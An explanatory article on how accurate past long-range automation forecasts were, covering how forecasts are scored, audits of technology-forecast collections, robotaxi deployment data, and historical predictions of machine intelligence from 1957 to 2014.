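# How accurate past long-range automation forecasts were, and what that implies for AI timelines

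## What automation forecasts claim and how they are scored

An automation forecast is a prediction of when machines will do work that people do now, or of what will happen when they do. Since the 1950s, researchers, companies, governments and writers have forecast machines that would drive, serve shoppers, do housework, replace workers or match human intelligence. An AI timeline is an automation forecast that gives a date by which artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect. The forecast horizon is the time from when a forecast is made to the date it names. Long-range forecasts have a horizon of ten years or more.

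In their 2023 review of predictions about automated cars, *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues point out that regulators need good timelines to write policy and budgets, and that the agencies that retrain drivers need them too. How much such timelines deserve trust depends on how earlier ones turned out, which is hard to establish because forecasters who seem to be predicting the same thing are often predicting different things.

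### Four claims about one taxi

A forecaster might predict that self-driving taxis will work in a demonstration, go on sale, reach a certain share of the market, or displace human drivers.

A claim about a demonstration is a capability forecast, because it predicts when a machine will first be able to do the task. According to Agrawal and colleagues' chronology, Google had tested cars on public roads in California by 2010 with a safety driver ready to take over, and gave its first ride without a safety driver aboard in Austin, Texas, in 2015. Even for a capability forecast, then, the date differs by five years depending on whether the wording allows a safety driver.

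Claims about sale and market share are deployment forecasts. Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to selected members in Phoenix in 2020. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that members of the public could hail its cars in 14 cities by September 2026. Market share is harder to define because it needs a denominator. Among 26 predictions of market share, Agrawal and colleagues found some that counted automated cars as a fraction of all vehicles and others that used new sales, miles travelled or revenue. Six gave no number, only phrases such as "critical mass".

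Whether an automation forecast is judged correct can depend on the denominator. The data firm YipitData estimated that robotaxis took 15% of the value of ride bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The same fleet would be a tiny share of all the cars in America. The choice between miles and rides also matters. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated from regulators' data that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, so counting miles makes the service look larger than counting rides does.

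A claim about displaced drivers is an impact forecast, which is a forecast about jobs, output or some other part of the economy. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reported data from the firm Gridwise showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. This is some evidence of displacement, but not proof, because drivers with fewer hours still have work and the declines may have other causes.

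Now suppose that someone in 2005 had made all four claims for 2015. The ride in Austin would make the claim about a demonstration true. The other three would be false, because nobody could yet buy a driverless ride, so the service had no market share and had displaced no drivers. People could therefore disagree about whether the forecaster was right while agreeing on the facts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, an engineer who audited several hundred old predictions, makes the same distinction for flying cars. Mullins counts a forecast that flying cars will exist by 2010 as realised, but not a forecast that they will be commonplace by then.

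### Measuring a miss

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that turn out correct. Scorers must decide how close an event has to be to its forecast date to count as a hit. Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the horizon in either direction, so a 1990 forecast for 2000 was a hit if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Mullins calculated that random guessing would score 8% with a tolerance of 10%, 21% with a tolerance of 30%, and 60% with a tolerance of 100%. Under this rule, an event that comes very early also counts as a miss, although a forecaster who wrote "by 2000" may have meant only a latest date.

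Timing error is the actual date minus the forecast date. If a forecaster expects a technology in 1990 and it appears in 1993, the error is +3 years; if it appears in 1987, the error is −3. A positive error means the forecast date was too early. Because positive and negative errors cancel when averaged, a forecaster who is once ten years too early and once ten years too late has an average signed error of zero but an average absolute error of ten years. An audit needs both figures, since the first measures whether forecasts tend to be early or late and the second measures how far off they are.

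The stretch factor divides the actual wait by the forecast wait, so a five-year delay counts for less on a long forecast than on a short one. If a company announces in 2010 that a product will arrive in 2015, and it arrives in 2020, the wait was ten years instead of five and the stretch factor is 2. If the company had forecast 2060 and delivered in 2065, the factor would be 55/50, or 1.1. A factor below 1 means the event happened earlier than forecast. For example, if an event forecast in 2010 for 2030 happens in 2020, the factor is 0.5.

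Unlike any of the above, calibration takes account of how sure the forecaster was. It is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster gives each of twenty events an 80% probability, about sixteen should happen. If only twelve do, the forecaster was overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Write 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, subtract that number from the stated probability, and square the result:

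Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The same forecast for an event that does not happen scores 0.8² = 0.64. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything. (Some authors add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles all these numbers.)

Suppose that five of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 50% each time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but those forecasts don't distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't. Another, who said 90% for the five that happened and 10% for the five that didn't, gets a better score of 0.01. The score is also what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70%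 chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% instead worsens the expected score to 0.30.

### Forecasts still waiting for their event

An unresolved forecast is one whose event has not happened yet. It counts as a miss in the hit rate once its date has passed. Its timing error is harder to score because we know only a minimum, which grows every year until the event happens.

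An auditor who drops forecasts because the predicted machine has no date of arrival leaves out the worst failures and understates the average error. In a hypothetical set of ten forecasts from 2000, each predicts a different machine for 2010. Five of the machines arrived, one a year from 2010 to 2014, so the average error for those five is two years. The other five had still not arrived in 2026, so each is at least sixteen years late. Including them at that minimum raises the average error for all ten to nine years.

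Mullins could compute a timing error only for forecasts whose event had occurred, which was 236 of the 423 in the statistical analysis. The finding that long-term forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late is based on those 236. Some of the other 187 had no arrival date to check, such as predictions that a state of affairs would continue. But any whose event had not yet occurred could only have added to the number that were too early.

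Forecasts whose dates lie in the future can bias a record in the opposite direction. Suppose that in 2020 ten people each named a task that a machine would first do in 2040, and that machines had done two of them by 2026. Scoring only those two would make the forecasts look at least fourteen years too late, even though machines may first do the other eight in 2040 or later.

### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

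In work for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Luke Muehlhauser tried in 2019 to find out how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be, and ran into several of these problems. He looked for existing audits, found a few that he thought were badly limited, and commissioned the one by Mullins. He concluded that we can learn little of value from the old forecasting exercises, and gave seven reasons.

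Vague wording is the first problem on Muehlhauser's list. Some old forecasts are precise enough to judge, such as the 1977 forecast that the average American car would get 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, and the 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. Muehlhauser contrasts these with a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear how many services count as "many", or whether a machine would qualify if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so a generous judge could call the forecast a hit and a strict judge could call it a miss. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true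 depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Auditors can convert such language into numbers. Mullins used a dictionary in which "soon" means one to five years, "significant" means more than 15%, and "likely" means that the event will happen. This makes the judging consistent, but the auditor chooses the numbers instead of the forecaster. The dictionary may explain why Mullins accepted 761 of 769 forecasts as specific enough to assess, while Muehlhauser took his examples of hopelessly vague forecasts from the same collection. Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming a judge in advance. For example, a question about an unconventional nuclear technology on the forecasting site Metaculus named two people to settle it and three physicists to break a tie.

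Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast predicted about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed, and one counted only from age 15. Checking is also difficult when countries disappear or statistical agencies change their categories. Mullins verified 57% of the assessable forecasts and lacked the time or reliable records to check the rest.

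The next two obstacles on the list, missing confidence levels and missing baselines, are why a hit rate means little on its own. Suppose half of a forecaster's predictions come true. If the forecaster gave each one a 50% chance, they were perfectly calibrated and their Brier score is 0.25. If they gave each one a 90% chance, their score is 0.41, which is much worse. Muehlhauser found that most of the old forecasters either stated no confidence or used words like "possibly", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities.

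Forecasts that state their confidence still need to be compared with a baseline, because some questions are easy. Anyone can correctly predict that world population will exceed 5 billion in ten years, or be perfectly calibrated about a fair coin. Suppose a forecaster predicts, for each of 100 cities, whether a driverless taxi service will open there next year, and gets 93 right. If services opened in only five of the cities, answering "no" every time would have got 95 right. A baseline can be as simple as assuming no change, extending a straight line through past data, or using a poll of educated people taken at the time. For questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the baseline can be random guessing, which would be right one time in two or one in three.

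For most old forecasts no such comparison exists, and an invented one can mislead. Mullins used 21% as the success rate for random guessing, which assumes that an event is equally likely in any of 59 years. A ten-year forecast, with a window of seven years, then has a 12% chance of being right by luck, and a 36-year forecast has a 38% chance because its window is much wider. Muehlhauser did not find this model convincing. It is also easy to beat, since an informed person in 1970 would be unlikely to have spread guesses evenly over six decades.

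Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate, because few of the exercises had any plan for checking the results and forecasters seldom competed on the same questions. An auditor can't easily tell what made one set of forecasts better than another, because nobody assigned methods at random. In Mullins's sample, 60 of the 61 forecasts classed as expert opinion came from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, so a poor result for experts in that sample may reflect only the performance of RAND's panel.

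The last obstacle is finding studies relevant to long-range automation forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies best avoid the other faults. He gave forecasters carefully worded questions and scored their probabilities. But most questions in his Good Judgment Project closed within six months, and when he published his earlier study of political experts in 2005, only a few of its ten-year forecasts had come due. His questions were also about elections, growth rates and defence budgets, not automation. Mullins's collection is long-range, but it contains more forecasts about population than about technology, and extrapolating birth rates is quite unlike an engineer's promise to build a robot.

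In a LessWrong discussion of *How feasible is long-range forecasting*, one reader objected that people keep asking for a yes or no answer to a question that is far too general. The reader suggested having calibrated forecasters predict the kinds of things one cares about, then checking how well they distinguish what will happen from what won't. For automation, that means scoring forecasts of demonstrations, sales, market shares and lost jobs separately.

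## Audits of large collections of technology forecasts

Since 2002, researchers have scored several large collections of old technology forecasts and found hit rates from 14% to about 80%. Much of the spread comes from differences in grading. Some researchers asked only whether a technology existed by the forecast date, while others also required it to have arrived close to that date.

### Whether the technology arrived

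In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, a famous work of futurism that listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities to rate each forecast as 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true), 2 (a good prediction that had come true), 3 (might yet happen), 4 (wrong) or 5 (wrong, and the judge could not see why anyone had made it). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

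The panel gave its highest ratings to forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers with many uses. It gave its lowest ratings to forecasts of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field.

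Averaging the judges' scores hides some disagreement. A forecast passed if four judges gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, even though half the panel thought it had not happened yet. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the list alone and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close, so counting near misses would raise the total to 74%.

Unusually, Kahn and Wiener left clues to how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that put these innovations before 2000. They also gave a second list of 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so anything on the main list should have been above 83%. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016)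 considers a milder reading, in which they meant only that most of the main list had a good chance, but the second list suggests they were more confident than that. If they gave each of the 100 forecasts a probability of 90%, and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Kahn and Wiener might have objected to this scoring, since they wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

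Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much better result, a mean score of 0.76 for 81 statements about military technology in 2020. The statements came from five sources of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army project and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded only the statements in fields they knew, and could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a statement that was half true. Where the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, adopted the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

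Kott and Perconti counted a statement as fully true if, by 2020, some developed country had tested a complete working system, put one on sale, or used one, even experimentally. They were therefore grading forecasts of capability. For example, a forecast of a robotic scout vehicle counted as fully true once someone had a fully tested prototype, whether or not any army relied on such vehicles.

Other audits concern the Delphi method, a way of collecting a group's judgment without a meeting. RAND developed it in the 1950s and 1960s to fix weaknesses in forecasts by expert panels, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). A coordinator sends each expert the same questionnaire, then sends back an anonymous summary of the answers, such as the median date and the range, often with the reasons people gave for unusual answers. The experts can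 then revise their answers, and after several rounds the coordinator takes the median of the final answers as the group's forecast. The experts can learn from one another's arguments without deferring to the most senior or most talkative person.

In *A case study of long-term Delphi accuracy* (2011), Parente and Anderson-Parente checked a Delphi forecast after 30 years. As Kott and Perconti summarise it, the 1981 forecast covered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

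Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, did the same for a 1987 panel of 50 licensed professionals and 31 possible developments. The panel was right about 80% of the time on whether a development would happen, and it tended to err by predicting developments that did not. Its dates were right to within one to five years, but Finley and Parente relied on 12 practitioners to say when many of the events had occurred. Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, describes a less successful Delphi forecast from 1969, whose contributors later found their forecasts over-optimistic. Many had become disillusioned with the whole project.

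### Whether it arrived on time

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports on a project by the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, for the US Defense Department. The group first verified 310 forecasts, then extended the work to 1,055 in 2012, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Carie Mullins worked on both the Tauri Group project and the 2018 audit, which used the earlier project's 30% rule for counting hits.

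That rule gives long forecasts a wider window, but in the earlier project they still did much worse than shorter ones. Kott and Perconti cite success rates of 38–39% for forecasts looking up to ten years ahead and 14% for those looking further.

Mullins found no such decline in the 2018 audit, which covered only horizons of ten years or more. Of 435 verified forecasts from 16 documents, 152 (35%) were hits. The hit rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20. Technology forecasts were hits 37% of the time, more than twice the 14% that the same firm had found with the same rule.

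The choice of documents may explain the difference. Two NASA documents supplied 65 of the 435 forecasts and 34 of the hits. If all 65 count as technology forecasts, which is likely given their subject, the other 63 technology forecasts produced only 13 hits, or 21%. Each forecast in one of the NASA documents came from someone doing research on the technology concerned. These researchers know more than outsiders do and have some control over whether their forecasts come true.

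Differences between the source documents also make it hard to compare forecasting methods. In both projects, forecasts that extended a numerical trend did better than expert opinion. Mullins put the hit rates at 48% for numerical trends and 16% for experts. But almost all the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 Delphi panel, and hit rates within the trend group ranged from 20% for a UN report on agriculture to 68% for one of the NASA documents. The two projects' results also conflict on what experts are good at. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts had the most events that eventually occurred, and concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and trends at predicting when. In the 2018 data, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts were followed by an event with a known date, compared with 52 of 78 trend forecasts.

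The audits provide less evidence about deployment. One exception is TechCast, which asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti cite TechCast's own checks, which found average errors of three years in one direction and one year in the other at a ten-year horizon. These checks apparently also used expert opinion to decide whether adoption had reached 30%.

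### Too late as often as too early

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it, despite their reputation for promising too much too soon. Mullins's 2018 data show a similar balance, with an average signed error within a year and a half of zero for forecasts from models, scenarios and trends. The RAND experts predicted dates that were on average 6.3 years too late.

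However, these averages leave out unresolved forecasts. For example, NASA forecast in 1975 that life support that recycled everything would be possible for large crews in space by 2000. Researchers checked again in June 2018 and found that it was not yet possible. The forecast was at least 18 years too early, but the average excludes it. The RAND experts' average likewise covers only the 19 forecasts whose events had a date.

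The effect on the overall balance could be large. If the 236 dated errors in the 2018 audit were split evenly between too early and too late, and the predicted events in half of the other 187 forecasts had still not happened, about 64% of all the errors would be too early.

The grading also creates errors in the other direction. Under Mullins's rules, a forecast that something will happen "within 20 years" gets a date in the middle of that period. If someone made this forecast in 1970 and the event came in 1975, the forecast was right, but its assigned date of 1980 is counted as five years too late.

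Mullins excluded from the statistics 12 forecasts that were off by more than 23 years. Nine of these gave a date later than the recorded event, and in five cases the event came before the forecast was made. One was a 1975 forecast about robotics for 1995, which the auditors judged to have come true in 1961. The forecaster probably had something more advanced in mind than a machine that had already existed for 14 years. Excluding the 12 forecasts reduces the effect of such misreadings, but similar ones that produced smaller errors would still be in the data.

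The date an audit assigns to an event can also reflect the period its sources cover rather than when the event happened. NASA forecast in 1975 that it would collect more data in space over the next 25 years than it had in 1974. The auditors dated this to 1988 because they had a source that described growth up to about that year. The middle of the forecast period was mid-1987, so they recorded an error of half a year for a prediction that had no real arrival date.

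Because of these problems, the even balance is approximate and applies only to technologies that arrived. It is still evidence against assuming that every forecast date is too early, because some technologies arrived well before their dates. Audits that record only whether something happened miss errors in timing. If a technology on Kahn and Wiener's list arrived 20 years early, Albright's method counts it as a hit like any other. The list also omits technologies that nobody forecast, which Kott and Perconti call an important subject for further research.

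### Computers and robots

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but their data did not explain why. This is surprising, since people have often predicted robots that never appeared. According to New Space Economy, the study examined nine attributes, including technology area, but only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. If forecasts about computers and robots more often used numerical trends or looked less far ahead, that could explain some of the difference.

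The other audits found similar results for computers. Albright's panel accepted about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication. Kott and Perconti found a mean score of 0.87 for 38 statements about sensing, networks, command systems and cyberwarfare, against 0.65 for 43 statements about weapons, protection and vehicles. If only scores above 0.5 count as correct, 84% of the information statements and 63% of the physical ones were correct. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time.

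Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and the trend continued. Lower costs let more people experiment, which produced further improvements. A forecaster could extend this trend and predict that businesses would use computers everywhere, even without knowing which machines they would buy, but had no comparable trend to extend for human hibernation.

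Forecasters may also have made safer claims about information than about hardware. Kott and Perconti's list includes the statement that the military would use computers widely on the battlefield, which required little foresight in the late 1990s, but its weapons statements include an aircraft laser that can destroy other aircraft. Without estimates from the 1990s of how likely each statement seemed, nobody can tell how much of the accuracy of the computing forecasts came from computing being predictable and how much from forecasters being cautious.

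There is less evidence on robots. Albright had no separate field for them. Kott and Perconti put unmanned tanks and robotic scouts among vehicles, a category that averaged only 0.66. Most graders gave those two statements full marks, but under a rule that a single tested prototype was enough. The robotics forecast that the auditors matched to 1961 also shows how loosely people can use the word "robot". The good record of robot forecasts therefore depends mainly on one firm's project and may not extend to robots in wide use.

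### Why the hit rates cannot be ranked

The main results look as if they belong in a league table:

| Forecasts | Number scored | Horizon | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list, 1967 | 100 | up to 33 years | average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | about 45% |
| Tauri Group's first collection | 310 | mostly under 20 years | arrival within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
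| Sixteen long-range documents | 435 | ten years or more | arrival within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Military technology in 2020 | 81 | 20–30 years | working system, with partial credit | mean of 0.76 |
| Mental health care, 1981 | 18 | 30 years | happened or not | 72% |
| Cognitive rehabilitation, 1987 | 31 | up to 30 years | happened or not | about 80% |

The rule for judging success can affect measured accuracy as much as the forecaster does. In the statistical analysis of the 16 documents, 36% of the forecasts were hits under the 30% rule. Counting every event that had occurred by 2018, however early or late, would raise this to 56%. For their 81 statements, Kott and Perconti got 76% by averaging the scores, 81% by accepting every statement that was at least half true, and 89% by asking whether the forecast pointed to a promising area of research. Accepting only statements that scored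 more than half a mark would have given 73%.

The forecasts also differ in difficulty, even within one document. NASA's forecast that it would collect more space data than in 1974 was a hit. Its forecast of spacecraft antennas 180 metres across, for a particular radio frequency, was a miss, because the largest in 2000 measured about nine metres, yet the two forecasts count equally. NASA also forecast in two places that satellites would return at least 10 trillion bits of images a day by 2000, so one mistaken belief counted as two misses. Kott and Perconti merged similar statements but kept contradictory ones. One source forecast an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another forecast that no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms. At least one of them had to be wrong, regardless of how well people can foresee military technology.

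Auditors chose most of these sources long after they were written. Kott and Perconti searched widely but kept only works with specific claims about 2020, and they remark on the "uncanny accuracy" of the novel. A different five works might have scored much higher or lower. Open Philanthropy selected the documents for Mullins, partly for their analytical rigour. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Mullins's study was preregistered, meaning that its plan was publicly recorded in advance. Preregistration makes it harder to change the tests to suit the results, but it doesn't make 16 hand-picked documents representative of all forecasts.

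A comparison with random guessing could in principle put the audits on one scale, but Mullins relied on an artificial model of a guesser and drew too strong a conclusion from the tests. Mullins tested whether each of the seven methods was significantly worse than guessing, found that none was, and concluded that all seven were better. That does not follow, because a small sample can fail to reveal a real difference. The experts' hit rate in the trimmed data was 17%, below the 21% for guessing. In a version of the test that kept the outliers, the experts had nine hits in 61 and a p-value of 0.04, so by the usual standard they did worse than chance.

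### Findings that do not depend on the ranking

Kahn and Wiener were overconfident under any of the gradings. Even if all of Hines's near misses count as hits, only 74% of their list came true, while their wording implies a figure above 83% and probably above 90%. This result covers only one pair of forecasters.

The average absolute timing error for the 236 dated events in Mullins's data was about six years. It was about five years for models and numerical trends and ten for the RAND experts. The true average is probably higher, because these figures leave out the largest errors and the events that had not yet occurred. A long-range forecast that names a single year therefore suggests much more precision than forecasters have achieved.

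The finding that computing forecasts were more accurate than forecasts in other fields also has fairly good support, because each comparison uses the same judges and the same rule. The difference appears in forecasts from the 1960s and the 1990s, and with both industrial scientists and Army researchers as judges. The audits don't establish how much of it comes from easier questions. Albright advises forecasters to look for steady trends in the underlying technology, but turning a trend into a date also requires knowing what level of performance the task needs. That level was easier to estimate for satellite television than for a machine that could think.

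## Predictions of general machine intelligence, 1957 to 2014

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, told a meeting of operations researchers that machines could already think, learn and create, and made four predictions for the next ten years. These are among several well-known forecasts of thinking machines whose dates were far too early. The evidence from larger collections of forecasts is more mixed, partly because researchers misread the best-known collection for four years.

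### Famous forecasts and their exact wording

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the talk in which Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be "the world's chess champion", "unless the rules bar it from competition". People often remember this as a prediction that a computer would beat the champion, as Rapaport, a computer scientist looking for the source, did in an exchange of emails with Simon (1998). IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997 but did not take his title. Since Simon and Newell had allowed for rules that kept computers out, 1997 is still a fair date for when their prediction came true. It took 40 years instead of ten, a stretch factor of 4.

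Their second prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Counting that as success would give a stretch factor of 3.9. But people had proposed the conjecture, so the date would be later if the machine must also discover the theorem. The third prediction, that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music, is even harder to date. Simon said in the same talk that the ILLIAC computer was already composing, and that a competent judge had found the results interesting.

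The fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs. This was wrong. The extract on Conversable Economist shortens the second option to "or of qualitative statements". In that form the prediction could hardly have failed, because psychologists already wrote most of their theories that way.

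Simon told Rapaport in 1998 that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again. This is hard to accept unless a forecast counts as right whenever the event eventually happens. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made a much better chess forecast. Their 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to Kasparov's level. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), they correctly predicted the year, 1997. But they were looking only two years ahead and had 30 years of ratings to extend, advantages that Simon and Newell lacked.

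Forecasts of general intelligence have no such scale. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In the same year the statistician I. J. Good judged it more likely than not that before the end of the century someone would build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Because Good claimed only a probability above 50%, one miss is weak evidence about his calibration.

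In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This is Minsky's most quoted forecast, but he later disputed the quotation, as Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* notes. His 1967 book, *Computation*, is a safer source. In it he made a longer and much vaguer forecast, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

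The roboticist Hans Moravec was more cautious about dates. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the brain's computing power, extrapolated the falling cost of computing, and predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, so his forecast cannot be fully judged until 2038.

| Forecast | Date named | Outcome by December 2026 | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 4 |
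| Simon, 1965: machines able to do any human work | 1985 | not yet | at least 3 |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | not yet | at least 1.7 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | 1997, if a generation is 30 years | open to dispute | about 2 |
| Minsky as quoted in 1970: average human intelligence | 1978 at the latest | open to dispute | about 7 |
| Moravec, 1988: human-level robots common | 2038 | not due | none yet |

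The two disputed outcomes depend on how one judges present AI systems, but the stretch factors barely change. The 1970 forecast has a stretch factor of 6.6 if the language models of 2023 had the general intelligence of an average person, and at least 7 if no machine has it yet.

Alan Turing's 1950 forecast for the year 2000 has also been repeated without its qualifications. He expected computers with a certain amount of memory to play his imitation game well enough that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) first describes this as an estimated 30% pass rate, but a page later describes it as a prediction that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000.

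Keenable's list of 29 AI predictions, one per person, includes only those that missed their deadlines, so it cannot show how often forecasters fail. A fairer test would use a set of forecasts collected before anyone knew the results.

### RAND's automation panel

The 1964 RAND study, which supplied nearly all the expert forecasts in Mullins's audit, is such a set. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi method to question six panels, one of them on automation. They approached roughly 150 people, and 82 took part. The automation panel's members each estimated the year by which a development had an even chance of happening, and the report lists 25 developments in order of the median estimate. It gives some of the medians in the text, and the order of the list limits what the others could be.

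The panel was good at predicting machines that would find and move records. It expected that between 1974 and 1979, computers would begin searching legal information and shops would begin checking credit through direct links to banks. The Lexis legal database opened in 1973, and card networks began approving purchases by computer in the 1970s.

The panel's forecast for language was much less accurate. It expected automatic translation with correct grammar in 10 to 15 years, but translation programs did not reliably produce grammatical text until developers adopted neural networks around 2016. The wait was about 52 years, or 3.5 to 5 times as long as predicted.

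The panel was also wrong about robots. It expected them to come into wide use as refuse collectors, "household slaves" and sewer inspectors between 1979 and 1990. Robots do inspect sewers, but no general household robot is in wide use, so that part of the forecast is at least 36 years late. Gordon and Helmer seem to have doubted it themselves, since they included household robots in their sketch of the year 2100 but not in the one for 2000.

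The panel's date for machine intelligence depended on the question. When Gordon and Helmer asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked instead about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and 1990 in the last round. No machine could answer a broad range of test questions in ordinary English before the language models of the 2020s, so the stretch factor is above 2 even for the easier question.

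The panel also predicted some developments too late. The last item on the list was centralised wiretapping, which the panel expected no earlier than 2024. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that American and British agencies were already tapping internet cables in bulk. Other items are impossible to score fairly. The panel expected people to print facsimile newspapers at home between 1990 and 2010, but in those years readers were moving to newspapers on screens.

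Gordon and Helmer also asked several panels for the year by which members were 90% sure that an event would have happened. It was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds year. If the panellists were well calibrated, about one event in ten, or two or three of the 25 automation items, should take more than 1.8 times the median wait. At least four did: grammatical translation, household robots, the machine that passes IQ tests, and the displacement of a quarter of the work force by office automation, which the panel expected by 1979. Three of these four were the items that most needed general intelligence. If the items were independent, four or more would take that long by chance about a quarter of the time, and several others are too vague to count. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, and of a much milder kind than the record of the famous forecasts would suggest.

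### The Armstrong and Sotala database

Armstrong and Sotala studied a much larger collection, of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered them from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year so that he could compare them. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. As in Mullins's audit, the midpoint rule can make a forecast look much shorter than the forecaster meant, because it turns "within 100 years" into 50 years.

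The predicted dates varied widely, and some experts' dates were fifty years apart. Still, 21 of the 62 predictions labelled expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%) gave a date 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and suggested that both groups were using similar psychological shortcuts. They had expected experts to struggle, because people develop good judgment through quick feedback on repeated tasks, and forecasters of the first human-level AI get no such feedback.

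They also tested the idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later re-analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, supports this result, finding almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017).

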